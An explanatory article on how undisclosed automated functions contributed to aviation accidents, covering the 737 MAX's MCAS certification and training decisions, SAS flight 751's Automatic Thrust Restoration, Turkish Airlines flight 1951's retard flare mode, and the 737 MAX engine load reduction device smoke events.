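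### What the FAA saw

The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decided on pilot training, was separate from the engineers who reviewed the MAX's design. Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA many times that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff had seen the expanded version during flight tests. That may well be true, but the people deciding on pilot training may still not have heard about it. In May 2015 the group expected several systems on the MAX to require simulator training, and MCAS was not among them.

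Boeing split its certification documents on MCAS between two plans, one for the stabilizer and one for the autopilot and flight control computers. The FAA at first kept the authority to approve the main safety analysis in each plan. In December 2016 it accepted the stabilizer analysis and delegated the approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other analysis because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. It certified the MAX that March. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

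The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that examined the certification at the FAA's request, reported in October 2019. In the passages the committee quotes, the panel found that Boeing's documents would not have made FAA engineers aware of key details, such as MCAS's inputs and the limits of its authority. Boeing had also failed to update some documents when it extended MCAS to lower speeds. The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but the information about it was so fragmented, and went to such disconnected groups, that its implications were hard to see.

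The panel thought that if the FAA's engineers had known the details of MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper, a document that sets out an unusual design question for the FAA and the manufacturer to resolve. None of the MAX's 88 issue papers was about MCAS. The panel believed that a paper on MCAS would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators. This judgement deserves some caution because the panel made it after two crashes, but whether the stabilizer could overpower the elevators was an obvious question to ask about software that moves the stabilizer to change how heavy the control column feels.

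Boeing had used the name MCAS before, on the KC-46, an air force tanker based on its 767 airliner, but that version was quite different from the one on the MAX. It had less authority, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and used at least two angle-of-attack sensors. The pilot could also stop it by pulling back on the control column. The panel concluded that, because of such differences, Boeing should have presented the MAX version as new.

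After the Lion Air crash, the FAA drafted a review of how it had certified MCAS. The review found gaps in the information Boeing had supplied, but no "noncompliances". The committee took this as a sign that the rules were inadequate. It is at least hard to argue that the rules worked well if a manufacturer could comply with them while the people who set the training requirements relied on an out-of-date description of MCAS.

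### Rating the hazard

A manufacturer also has to rate how dangerous each failure would be. The usual scale runs from minor through major and hazardous to catastrophic. A catastrophic failure is one the FAA would expect to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. Higher ratings require stronger protection, and under FAA guidance the failure of a single component should not cause a catastrophe. The rating therefore helped determine whether MCAS could rely on one angle-of-attack vane. Boeing did not rate an unwanted MCAS movement as dangerous enough to require a second sensor.

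According to notes from a May 2014 meeting, Boeing rated a failure of MCAS as minor if a warning alerted the pilots and major if nothing did. Boeing dropped the idea of a dedicated warning light. For an unwanted movement, the important factor was how quickly pilots would recognise it and respond. Boeing assumed that they would recognise it as a runaway stabilizer and deal with it within about four seconds.

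That figure came from FAA guidance. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the FAA's assumptions about recognition and reaction times, and noted that pilots in past accidents had sometimes taken much longer.

On 1 November 2012 a Boeing engineer emailed colleagues about a simulator assessment in which the stabilizer ran away during a wind-up turn, a steep turn that the pilot progressively tightens. One test pilot, with good teamwork in the cockpit, recognised the problem and reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to reach for the cutout switch, and judged the result catastrophic because he could not stop the aircraft from exceeding its speed limit.

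Boeing recorded both results in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, in nearly identical wording. It gave four seconds as the typical reaction time and noted that the slow reaction had been catastrophic. At least four authorized representatives prepared, reviewed or received these documents. Boeing told the committee it could find no record of sharing them with the FAA, and no specific rule required it to.

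The test cannot show how long an airline crew would have taken on an ordinary flight. It involved very few pilots, in a simulator, and a wind-up turn is a much harsher manoeuvre than a climb after take-off. But these were test pilots taking part in an assessment, so they had more reason than most to expect something to go wrong, and no false alerts distracted them.

Whether a pilot responded in four seconds or ten mattered more after the redesign. At the rate recorded on the Lion Air flight, MCAS moves the stabilizer about one degree in four seconds and its full 2.5 degrees in ten, so a slow reaction to a single activation could more than double the movement. If the original version ran at the same rate, it would have reached its 0.6-degree limit in less than three seconds, before even a prompt pilot had responded, and the stabilizer would have moved no further if the pilot reacted slowly.

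### The circular part of the argument

The engineer who wrote the 2012 email saw that the rating depended on what pilots knew. He asked whether pilots who knew about the system and had been trained on it would respond quickly enough to justify a hazardous rating, or whether the failure should be rated catastrophic on the assumption that some pilots would not recognise it in time. In later documents, Boeing rated the failure hazardous for the wind-up turn, "with pilot training to recognize the runaway" and teamwork.

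Boeing then removed MCAS from the training. It had already decided that it could do without a second sensor because pilots would recognise a failure, and that it could leave MCAS out of the manual because pilots did not need to know about it. Each decision looks defensible by itself, but together they made the aircraft's safety depend on pilots recognising the effects of a function nobody had told them about.

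Boeing could reply that this was not circular, since every 737 pilot had learned the procedure for a runaway stabilizer and the rating required no more than that. This is fair if an unwanted MCAS movement looks like a runaway, but the stop-start movement on the accident flights did not look much like one. The manual could have described MCAS and told pilots to treat that pattern as a runaway. Instead, they had to work out the connection themselves.

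Some Boeing staff came close to identifying the problem. In December 2015 an authorized representative asked whether the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor could affect MCAS. In June 2016, after the redesign, a test pilot found that MCAS kept undoing his trim during a low-speed manoeuvre, and an engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was wrong. A colleague answered that MCAS would shut down immediately, but the software had no such protection.

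Another engineer asked whether the test pilot's difficulty was a safety issue and was told that it probably wasn't, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". The pilots of Lion Air flight 610 fought MCAS and ended up in a large mistrim before the plane crashed.

At a meeting on 22 June 2016, engineers decided against a redesign to deal with false readings. According to the minutes, other systems such as the stick shaker would also react to the failure, and MCAS was "small in comparison". The engineers had correctly predicted the other alerts but seem to have treated them as a reason to worry less about MCAS. In flight, those alerts made MCAS harder to identify. Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that its engineers and test pilots had considered repeated activations during development and judged them no worse than a single one. It added that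 the reasoning was in an email rather than in the formal certification documents.

Not everyone higher up at Boeing knew these points either. Teal told the committee that when he approved MCAS he did not know that it used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

### Brazil's different decision

Brazil is the usual example of a country that handled MCAS differently. Its aviation regulator, ANAC, evaluated Boeing's proposed differences training in Miami in October 2017, with the 737-800 as the base aircraft. It issued its first report on 10 January 2018, nine months before the Lion Air crash. Accounts generally say ANAC listed MCAS in that report as a difference between the 737-800 and the MAX and required pilots to train on it. If so, ANAC decided that pilots should know about MCAS after reviewing the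 same aircraft and much the same training as the FAA.

It is much less clear what Brazilian pilots learned in 2018. An entry in a differences table can lead to a thorough lesson or to a single slide in a computer course. From a slide like the ones Boeing showed Southwest in 2014, pilots would have learned the name and purpose of MCAS, but they might not have learned that it could act on a false reading or start again after they had trimmed. Even a bare mention would have helped a little, by giving a pilot who saw the trim wheels turning unexpectedly one more explanation to consider.

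The detailed requirements in ANAC's current report date from March 2021, after both crashes and Boeing's redesign of the software, so they cannot stand in for the training of 2018. They do show what a regulator asks for once it regards MCAS as important:

- Ground training has to cover how MCAS works, how it can fail and what alerts the crew will see. Pilots take it when they first train on the MAX and again in recurrent courses.
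- Pilots practise recognising a runaway stabilizer at least every 36 months. Instructors demonstrate what the control column does in that situation, and teach pilots to relieve the force on it with the electric trim before they use the cutout switches.
- Training for unreliable airspeed has to include a falsely high angle-of-attack reading.
- Pilots also learn how to set priorities when a single fault produces several alerts.

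The advice to trim before using the cutout switches would have been particularly useful to the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302.

### Boeing's defence

At the committee's hearing in October 2019, Muilenburg gave Boeing's main reason for leaving MCAS out of the manual. He cited the reasonable principle that training material should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft, and said Boeing tried not to add more information than they would find useful.

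The committee replied that this was not the reason in Boeing's own records. In 2013 the team had written about cost, certification and training, not about overloading pilots. That damages Boeing's account of its motives, but a company can reach a sound decision for commercial reasons, so the records don't prove that the principle of not overloading pilots was wrong or that it could not have justified leaving MCAS out.

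KNKT's report on the Lion Air crash pointed out that a crew who did not know about MCAS might mistake its movements for those of Speed Trim, although MCAS moved the stabilizer faster. If so, pilots needed the information to respond correctly, and MCAS belonged in the manual by Muilenburg's own test. In January 2019, three months after the crash, Boeing still maintained in a letter to the FAA that its reasons for removing MCAS from the training material were valid. By the October hearing, John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, accepted that pilots wanted more information and promised to put it in the manuals. In January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator training for every MAX pilot.

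Boeing also argued that it had not hidden MCAS from the FAA. Its lawyers told the committee in September 2020 that employees had disclosed MCAS by name to regulators and airlines over many years and had expressly called it "new". The committee largely accepted this but objected to how Boeing had presented MCAS. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that in early briefings Boeing had described it as a modification to Speed Trim that would activate only under limited conditions, so the FAA did not give it much attention. Telling the FAA about MCAS also did not inform pilots, because the FAA would have had to require that pilots be told, and Boeing had asked it not to.

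Boeing's remaining argument is that it accurately described MCAS as part of the Speed Trim system, and the committee agreed that this was technically true. That classification may help an engineer who wants to know which system a piece of software belongs to, but it was a poor guide for pilots, who need to know what the aircraft will do. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that MCAS also had a different purpose from Speed Trim, since it used the stabilizer to change the feel of the column and not to trim the aircraft.

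The committee found it difficult to tell whether Boeing had meant to deceive anyone or had used poor judgement. It observed that pilots did not get the information in either case.

### The criminal cases

Prosecutors alleged deception but have not won a conviction. A federal jury in Texas acquitted Forkner of wire fraud in March 2022. Boeing itself was charged with conspiring to defraud the United States over what its technical pilots had told the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group about MCAS. The company pleaded not guilty at a hearing in January 2023, according to the US Department of Justice.

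The case never went to trial. In 2025 the Justice Department made a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing and asked the court to dismiss the charge. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the victims' families, and safety and quality measures. Judge Reed O'Connor granted the request on 6 November 2025. The Daily Record's *US appeals court upholds decision to dismiss Boeing criminal case* (2026) quotes him as saying that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but he held that he had no authority to reject it.

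Relatives of the victims appealed, arguing that the Justice Department had violated their rights under the Crime Victims' Rights Act. The Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court that covers Texas, ruled against them on 31 March 2026. Curley (2026), in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, reported on 26 May that the court had also refused to rehear the case, saying it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal. According to ch-aviation, Boeing will avoid prosecution as long as it complies with the agreement.

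## Two autothrottle functions that airline crews did not know

Years before the 737 MAX flew, two airliners crashed after their autothrottles did something the crews had no reason to expect. The first crashed in Sweden in 1991. Its manufacturer had described the autothrottle function involved, but nobody at the airline knew about it. The pilots of the second, which crashed in the Netherlands in 2009, were familiar with the function involved from ordinary landings, but nobody had told them that it relied mainly on one altimeter.

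### Ice in both engines

Scandinavian Airlines (SAS) flight 751 left Stockholm's Arlanda airport for Copenhagen on the morning of 27 December 1991 with 129 people aboard. The aircraft was an MD-81, a McDonnell Douglas jet with two engines at the rear of the fuselage. It had arrived from Zurich the night before with very cold fuel in its wings, and clear ice had formed on top of the wings. According to the Swedish Board of Accident Investigation's *Air Traffic Accident on 27 December 1991 at Gottrora, AB county* (1993), a mechanic climbed a ladder, put one knee on the left wing and felt the front of it with his hand. He found slush but no ice, because the ice lay further back. The de-icing crew then sprayed the wings but did not remove the clear ice.

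Pieces of ice broke away as the aircraft lifted off, and both engines sucked them in. The ice bent the tips of the fan blades at the front of each engine and disturbed the airflow behind them. The right engine began to surge 25 seconds after the captain started to raise the nose for take-off. In a surge, the compressor can no longer hold its pressure, and air shoots forward through the engine. The crew heard bangs and felt jerks like heavy braking. Repeated surges can quickly destroy an engine, but they normally stop if the pilot reduces power enough.

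### What Automatic Thrust Restoration did

Some airlines cut thrust soon after take-off to reduce noise near airports. The FAA raised concerns when it approved this practice, which led McDonnell Douglas to add Automatic Thrust Restoration (ATR), a function that increases thrust if an engine fails. The FAA certified ATR in March 1983, and it became standard on the type, even for airlines such as SAS that never used the noise procedure.

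ATR armed itself on each take-off once three conditions were met:

- The flight director, which gives pilots steering guidance, was in take-off mode.
- The aircraft was more than 350 feet above the ground.
- Both engines were producing less than go-around thrust.

ATR acted if the engines differed by at least 0.25 in engine pressure ratio and by at least 7 percent in fan speed. Engine pressure ratio is the pressure at an engine's outlet divided by the pressure at its inlet, and pilots use it as a gauge of thrust. During the first surge, the pressure ratios were 1.943 and 1.657, a difference of 0.286, and the fan speeds were 97.9 and 78.5 percent, a difference of 19.4 percentage points.

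Until then the autothrottle had been holding the thrust levers still, as it normally does during take-off. Within a second of the surge, it switched to targeting go-around thrust, and about nine seconds later the levers began to move forward.

The autothrottle always moves both levers together, so it also increased power on the right engine, which was surging but still running. More throttle would have done no harm if that engine had stopped. The target rose as the aircraft climbed, and the damaged fans produced less pressure than normal for a given amount of throttle, so the autothrottle had to push the levers further to reach the target.

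About 18 seconds after the first surge, the captain reduced power by pulling the right lever back roughly 10 percent of its travel. But the autothrottle had already moved it forward by 7 percent, so it ended up only 3 percent below its original position. When he let go, it began to move forward again. The investigators could not establish whether a reduction of 10 percent from the original position would have stopped the surging.

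The left engine began to surge 39 seconds after the right one. Its lever was then at about 89 percent of full travel, whereas the right lever had been at about 70 percent when the right engine began to surge. The right engine failed after 51 seconds of surging, and the left one failed two seconds later. The captain glided down through cloud, emerged no more than 300 metres above the ground and aimed for a field. Trees tore off most of the right wing and the fuselage broke into three pieces, but everybody survived.

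### What the manuals contained

McDonnell Douglas had described ATR in two manuals, and SAS had both. The FAA-approved flight manual covered the function under the heading "Manual Thrust Cutback Procedures for Noise Abatement", and the operating manual for crews covered it under a heading about selecting the take-off mode.

However, SAS pilots worked from a handbook that the airline had adapted from the manufacturer's operating manual, and ATR was not in it. Nobody at SAS knew the function existed, so the airline had not trained its pilots on it. Searching the manuals for its name would not have helped, because McDonnell Douglas did not introduce the term Automatic Thrust Restoration until 1992. The company had also left the function out of its own manual for pre-delivery test flights.

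The Swedish Board of Accident Investigation put the responsibility on SAS. An airline is obliged to know its aircraft's manuals, and the investigators thought a careful enough reading would have revealed the function. This is a fair statement of the airline's duty, but the main description was easy to miss. It was in a section on cutting thrust to reduce noise, which readers at an airline that did not do this had little reason to study. McDonnell Douglas had classified ATR by the procedure it was invented for, although it could also act on other take-offs.

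The pilots were also unlikely to discover ATR from the instruments. It had no indicator light, and the only signs that it had acted were a new abbreviation on the mode display, a different lit button on the thrust panel, and the movement of the levers. Neither pilot noticed these in the shaking cockpit, where the engine readings were already hard to follow. A related function on the same aircraft, which adds fuel if an engine fails during a reduced-thrust take-off, had both an indicator lamp and an off switch. Pilots could stop ATR only by switching off the autothrottle or holding the levers against it.

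### How much the missing knowledge mattered in Sweden

The investigators named SAS's inadequate procedures for removing clear ice as the cause of the accident. They listed two contributory causes: the pilots had not been trained to identify and stop engine surges, and ATR had increased power without their knowledge.

Ice should rank first among the causes. SAS had known about clear ice on this aircraft type since 1985, and a 1988 bulletin to its pilots described it as the greatest current threat to flight safety. Another SAS MD-81 took off from Arlanda 18 minutes after flight 751 with ice still on its wings, and engineers later replaced five damaged fan blades. If SAS had made sure flight 751's wings were clear, its pilots would not have needed to know about ATR.

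But ATR probably caused the damaged aircraft to lose all engine power. The investigators thought the left engine would probably not have surged at its original thrust. If the pilots had also reduced power enough on the right engine, both engines would probably have kept running and the aircraft could have returned to Arlanda.

It is less clear that knowing about ATR would have saved the engines. A pilot who had read both manuals would have expected ATR to respond to a failed engine, not a surging one. The FAA had not foreseen that a surge could trigger it either. The investigators claimed only that informed pilots would have been more likely to notice the mode change and better prepared to act.

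The airline's emergency checklist for a surging engine already began with switching off the autothrottle and then reducing thrust. A crew who followed these steps would have stopped ATR without knowing it existed, which supports the view that a good procedure can make up for a missing explanation. But SAS did not ask pilots to memorise the steps or practise them in the simulator. In a trial, reaching the first step took about as long as the engines had lasted. The first officer suspected a compressor stall within about ten seconds and later took the checklist out, but neither pilot consulted it. The captain did what seemed natural and pulled the lever back with the autothrottle still on.

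### What changed after flight 751

In April 1992 the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual. It included a warning that a surge could activate ATR and a procedure for a surge during take-off, starting with disconnecting the autothrottle. SAS added ATR to its pilots' handbook, and McDonnell Douglas wrote to airlines about the function.

The Swedish report ended with 15 recommendations. It asked the Swedish aviation authority to seek a way for airlines to deactivate ATR, which the investigators thought should be available to those that did not use the noise procedure. It also asked for the first steps against a surge to become memory items that pilots practise regularly in the simulator. Other recommendations covered ice checks, quality assurance at SAS, and limits on approving new versions of old aircraft without a new type certificate. (The FAA had certified the MD-81 in 1980 as a development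 of the DC-9, a design it had approved in 1965.)

### A landing mode at 2,000 feet

Turkish Airlines flight 1951 was approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport on 25 February 2009 with 135 people aboard. The first officer was flying the Boeing 737-800 from the right-hand seat. He was new to airline flying, so the captain was also his instructor, and a third pilot sat behind them to watch for mistakes.

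The 737-800 has two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by timing a radio signal's return. The left one supplies the captain's display and the right one the first officer's. The single autothrottle normally uses the left altimeter and would switch to the right one only if the left one marked its own reading as faulty (Dutch Safety Board, *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009*, 2010).

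On this flight the left altimeter gave a height of minus 8 feet and marked it as usable. An altimeter can read slightly below zero when the aircraft is on its wheels, and minus 8 was within the range the system was designed to accept, although the true height can never be minus 8 feet. The autothrottle therefore kept using the left altimeter and did not use the right one, which was working. MCAS later depended on one angle-of-attack vane in much the same way.

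The function that responded to the false height was called "retard flare". It makes the autothrottle pull the thrust levers back to idle for the flare, when an aircraft raises its nose just before touchdown to soften the landing. It activates when the radio height is below 27 feet, the flaps are extended by more than 12.5 degrees, the autothrottle is controlling speed, and the aircraft is not holding a selected altitude or moving towards one. With the height at minus 8 feet, the first condition was true throughout the approach. The others became true when the crew, at 2,000 feet with the flaps at 15, selected a fixed rate of descent, and the levers went to idle.

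The first officer's autopilot used the right-hand altimeter, which was reading correctly, so it did not act as if the aircraft were landing. It kept following the glide path, the radio beam that marks the descent to the runway. With the engines idling, it could do that only by raising the nose further and further, and the aircraft slowed down.

| Local time | Height | Airspeed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
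| By 10:24:23 | 2,000 ft | about 168 knots | The levers go to idle and RETARD appears |
| 10:24:46 | about 1,300 ft | about 169 knots | The aircraft reaches the glide path |
| 10:25:23 | about 750 ft | 144 knots | Speed falls below the selected value |
| 10:25:47 | about 460 ft | about 107 knots | The stick shaker starts |
| 10:25:56 | about 350 ft | | A pilot moves the levers fully forward |

When the stick shaker activated, the first officer immediately pushed the control column and thrust levers forward. The captain then took over the controls, which probably interrupted him. The autothrottle was still on, so it pulled the levers back to idle. Most pilots in Sarter and Woods's 1993 experiment had not allowed for this kind of reversal. One of the pilots disconnected the autothrottle three seconds after the warning began, but nobody applied full thrust for another six seconds. By then the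 aircraft had stalled too low to recover. It hit a field about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway, killing nine people, including all three pilots.

### What the crew could see

The captain's display showed the false height of minus 8 feet with no failure flag, while the first officer's display showed the correct height. Both displays showed the word RETARD. Pilots knew this as the normal mode for the last moments of a landing, so seeing it at 2,000 feet indicated that something was wrong. But it did not show which altimeter had caused the change, and none of the three intervened in the more than 80 seconds it was displayed before the stick shaker started.

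The approach made the loss of thrust harder to notice. Air traffic controllers had turned the aircraft towards the runway while it was still above the glide path, so the crew had to descend and slow down at the same time. That requires little thrust, and the levers moved to idle just when a pilot would have expected them to.

The pilots had noticed the altimeter fault. The landing gear warning sounded several times during the descent, first at more than 8,000 feet, and the captain responded by saying "radio altimeter". About 70 seconds before the stick shaker, the third pilot remarked that the radio altimeter had failed, and the captain agreed. They knew which instrument was wrong but not which other systems used its readings. Because the right-hand autopilot was engaged and the right-hand display showed correct readings, a pilot could reasonably have thought that a fault on the left mattered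 little.

### What Boeing had told airlines

The crew manuals contained no procedure for a radio altimeter fault in flight and did not explain how a faulty left altimeter would affect other automatic systems. Training did not cover this either. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that the pilots did not know, and could not have known, that the autothrottle was using the false height.

Boeing had issued a related warning five years earlier. In 2003, an airline asked about a passage in the crew manual on using the autopilot with a failed radio altimeter. Boeing responded in January 2004 by adding an instruction to its Dispatch Deviation Guide, which maintenance staff and pilots consult before departure if equipment is not working. If a radio altimeter was inoperative, the instruction was "do not use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for approach and landing". The guide did not cover an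 altimeter that failed after take-off.

In June 2004 a Boeing safety board discussed two flights on which false height readings had set off the retard mode, one at 2,100 feet and one at 1,200. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, the board decided that this was not a safety problem. Boeing thought such a failure was very unlikely below 500 feet, and that pilots had enough warnings to recover in time.

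Boeing had few reports to the contrary. It learned of only two activations of the retard mode in 2008, although it estimated that one of a 737's two altimeters had given a false height without a failure flag 456 times that year. Data from the aircraft that crashed contained 148 false heights over 1,143 flights. The retard mode had also activated on two of that aircraft's recent flights, but neither crew reported this because the fault did not recur on the way home and could not be reproduced on the ground. Turkish Airlines had been complaining to Boeing about the altimeters since 2001, but it suspected moisture and corrosion and treated the faults as a maintenance problem. It replaced antennas and fitted gaskets but did not tell its pilots about the faults.

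A week after the crash, the Dutch Safety Board (2009) warned Boeing and asked it to consider extending the 2004 instruction to faults that arise in flight. Boeing declined to add this to the checklists that crews use in the air. It argued that a checklist has to start from a failure that pilots can readily identify, and a false height reading raised no alert. It also argued that the right response could depend on which altimeter had failed and which software the aircraft had, and that switching off the autothrottle would deprive crews of equipment that might still be working. Boeing added that an airline's aircraft might respond differently from one another in ways that were "transparent to the pilots".

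Those objections to a checklist are reasonable, and the Dutch Safety Board partly accepted them, but they do not explain why Boeing told pilots nothing. The Board said Boeing could have sent airlines a bulletin in 2004 and later added the information to the crew manual, as it usually does when a system behaves differently from how pilots might expect. Boeing could not say why it had not done so. The differences between aircraft were also a reason to give pilots more information. From 2006, some new 737s had software that allowed the retard mode only if the two altimeters agreed to within 20 feet, but about 1,200 older aircraft could not use it. Turkish Airlines flew both kinds. In tests, even the newer software did not always prevent the fault.

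### How much the missing knowledge mattered in Amsterdam

A pilot who knew that the autothrottle relied on the left altimeter would have had good reason to disconnect the autothrottle when the captain and the third pilot agreed that the altimeter had failed. That was early enough to prevent the crash easily. The crew could also have prevented it without this knowledge. The airspeed was on both displays, the speed indicator changed colour and flashed as the aircraft slowed to 126 knots, and the nose was far too high. The two earlier crews had landed the same aircraft safely after the same fault.

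The airline's rules also required the crew to abandon the approach, because visibility was poor and they had not finished preparing for the landing by 1,000 feet. They were still working through the landing checklist below 750 feet, which took up attention needed for monitoring the speed. The Dutch investigators also criticised the controllers for turning the aircraft in so close to the runway without first clearing it to a lower altitude, and they found that the third pilot had not been an effective safeguard. European rules had not required the captain to practise recovering from a stall warning since he qualified on the aircraft type. In a summary for the Flight Safety Foundation, Lacagnina (2010) called the crew's reactions to the warning "uncoordinated and incorrect".

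The investigators attributed the accident to a "convergence of circumstances", a judgement that commentators have criticised as either too harsh or too lenient towards Boeing. The report's main conclusion names the failure to monitor speed and the botched recovery. That makes it hard to accept the aviation writer James Albright's complaint, in *case study turkish airlines 1951*, that the investigators blamed Boeing's design and treated the crew "as if they were bystanders". Duvar English's *Boeing's responsibility 'buried' in safety report on fatal 2009 Turkish Airlines crash* relays a New York Times report, published while the 737 MAX was grounded, that unpublished expert studies had criticised Boeing's design choices and safety assessments more harshly than the final report did.

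The crew's failure to watch the speed probably mattered more here than their missing knowledge, because a crew that watched the speed would have noticed a loss of thrust from any cause. The missing knowledge still mattered a good deal, because Boeing's decision in 2004 relied on pilots noticing the effects of the fault in time, and those pilots did not know that an altimeter failure was a reason to watch the thrust.

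The Dutch investigators made 11 recommendations. They asked Boeing to make the radio altimeters more reliable, and American and European regulators to see that the autothrottle's response to false heights was corrected. They asked all three to assess an audible low-speed warning, and the regulators to require it if it proved effective. They also asked Boeing to review its stall recovery procedure, including the use of the autothrottle, and regulators to require regular practice at recovering from a stall on approach. The other recommendations covered fault reporting, Turkish Airlines' safety programme and air traffic control. The investigators did not ask Boeing to tell pilots in their manual which altimeter the autothrottle used, although they had criticised the company for leaving such information out.

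## Protective devices on the 737 MAX that surprised crews

In 2023, smoke filled two Southwest Airlines 737 MAX aircraft moments after birds hit their engines. A safety feature inside the engine, the load reduction device, worked as intended both times but also let hot oil into the air supply. The pilots' manuals did not mention the device, and investigators at the FAA compared this with the omission of MCAS.

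### What the load reduction device does

CFM International, a joint venture of GE Aerospace and Safran, makes the MAX's LEAP-1B engines. If a bird breaks a blade of the large fan at the front of an engine, the fan goes out of balance and shakes the engine and the aircraft. The load reduction device then frees the unbalanced fan from its supports, as FlightGlobal explains. Without the device, the engine would need heavier parts to withstand the shaking.

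Like a mechanical fuse, the device gives way at a certain load, and less of the fan's vibration then reaches the rest of the aircraft. Pilots cannot prevent or undo this. Although the device is hardware, it is an automated control function because it changes what the engine does without a command.

EASA's *Potential Risk Management Issue after Engine Load Reduction Device Activation* (2025), a bulletin from the European aviation regulator, describes how, when the device gives way, oil also leaks from a sump and its supply tubes into the air flowing through the engine's core. The aircraft draws its cockpit and cabin air, called bleed air, from the compressor just downstream of the leak, so the oil enters that supply. The cockpit gets most of its air from the left engine, while the cabin gets air from both. Damage to the left engine can therefore send smoke into the cockpit and the cabin, and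 damage to the right engine only into the cabin.

A valve between each engine and the air conditioning can stop the smoke. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* on the second bird strike gives three ways in which it closes:

- The engine's core slows to below 62 percent on its speed gauge.
- A pilot moves the engine start switch to cutoff.
- A pilot pulls the engine fire switch.

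A badly damaged engine may slow down enough for the valve to close by itself. But if the engine stays above that speed, smoke will keep entering the aircraft until the crew shut the engine down or cut off the air it supplies.

### Havana and New Orleans

Southwest flight 3923 hit birds soon after leaving Havana for Fort Lauderdale on 5 March 2023. At least one turkey vulture went into the right engine, according to SupplyChainBrain's *FAA Examines Boeing 737 Smoke Risks After Bird Strikes*, which carries a Bloomberg report. Damage to the fan set off the load reduction device, and flight attendants reported heavy smoke in the cabin. The pilots shut down the engine and returned to Havana, where one passenger suffered a minor injury during the evacuation. A Boeing safety review board decided the event was not a safety concern, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Government watchdog urges FAA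 to address Boeing Max engine issue*.

On 20 December a bald eagle went into the left engine of Southwest flight 554 as it climbed away from New Orleans with 139 people aboard. The aircraft shook violently, the engine lost thrust and a fire warning sounded. The captain called for the checklist for an engine fire or severe engine damage. The first officer had started reading it when "acrid white smoke" filled the cockpit in what the pilots later estimated was no more than five seconds.

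The first officer could not see the captain clearly, and the captain had trouble reading his instruments. The captain thought he might have to fly with only his head-up display, a transparent screen at eye level that the first officer did not have. Both pilots put on oxygen masks and continued the checklist, which required the first officer to pull the engine fire switch. The smoke then began to clear quickly, and they landed with nobody hurt. Firefighters found no sign of a fire.

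Flight recorder data show that about 15 seconds after the eagle struck, the engine's core had slowed enough to close the valve automatically. The valve may already have shut, stopping the flow of smoke, by the time the pilots had put on their masks and reached the fire switch. In that case the switch was only a backup on this flight, though it would have been essential if the engine had kept running. The automatic closing came too late to keep the cockpit clear of smoke.

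The recorder also shows that the oil in the engine's tank fell from 16.25 quarts to 3.5 in about 43 seconds, a loss of roughly 12 litres. Only some of this entered the air supply. Hoodline's *Feds Rip FAA Over 737 MAX Engine Smoke Scare in Cockpits* (2026), summarising a later government audit, reports that more than a quart can get there.

The NTSB learned about the New Orleans flight from the FAA in November 2024, almost 11 months after it happened. Southwest broke no rule by not reporting it. Airlines must report in-flight fires and engine failures that throw out debris other than through the exhaust, but this engine had released oil and smoke.

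### What pilots could read about the device

An internal FAA memo from October 2024 noted that no pilot manual mentioned the load reduction device, and described this as "very concerning", "much like MCAS". AVweb's *Pilots In Dark About Safety System Behind Cabin Smoke Incidents* (2024) quotes the memo from the Seattle Times, which obtained a copy. Rosenblatt's *FAA response to Boeing MAX engine issue comes under scrutiny* (2025) reports that pilots' unions said they had not known about the device.

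CFM replied that such devices had been in wide use for more than 20 years and had worked as designed. Boeing's 777 and 787 already had them, but the device was new to the 737. Pilots could not control it, but they could see and smell one of its side effects and do something about it, which was a reason to include the device in their manual. Boeing acknowledged that it expected oil to escape from the sump when the device acted. It is less clear whether anyone at Boeing had traced the oil's path to the cockpit before the Havana flight.

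The comparison with MCAS is fair as a complaint about disclosure, but the two functions behave very differently. The load reduction device acts once, on an engine that is already badly damaged, and does not move the flight controls. The checklist the New Orleans crew used already contained the step that isolates the engine, so pilots did not have to discover a remedy themselves.

The crews had no reason to expect smoke after severe engine vibration. If they had known to expect it, the New Orleans pilots might have put on their masks before they lost sight of each other. The Havana crew might have known that the smoke probably came from oil and not from a fire in the aircraft. They might still have evacuated, which would have been understandable with heavy smoke in the cabin.

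Knowing the cause of the smoke also helps a crew choose between checklists. The 737 has a checklist for smoke, fire or fumes that is separate from the engine checklist, and cockpit smoke often has an electrical source. A crew who started with the smoke checklist could leave the damaged engine connected to the air supply for longer. The New Orleans pilots did not have to choose, because the captain had called for the engine checklist before the smoke appeared.

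In a February 2024 bulletin, Boeing told pilots to use the checklist for an engine fire or severe damage first if engine trouble and smoke appeared together. Southwest and American Airlines sent guidance to their pilots the same month. In late 2024 Boeing updated its quick reference handbook, the book of checklists that pilots use in flight, and expanded the system descriptions in the operations manual.

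By then any pilot could look up the information, but it had not reached all of them. Before its June 2025 report, the NTSB talked to several MAX pilots and found that some might not be fully aware of the two events, according to Aviation Week's *NTSB Urges Swift Action, More Awareness On CFM Leap Safety System*.

### The FAA's dispute over take-offs

In the October 2024 memo, the FAA's accident investigators proposed that 737 MAX pilots take off with the air supply from one or both engines shut off until Boeing and CFM had a permanent fix. One version of the proposal covered only the left engine, which supplies most of the cockpit's air. With that supply shut off, smoke could not enter the cockpit if a bird destroyed the engine during the climb.

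The investigators' main reason was that a bird strike is most likely near the ground, since birds usually fly low. The crew would then have the least height and time to spare, and would already be dealing with a failed engine. The memo described the risk as potentially catastrophic.

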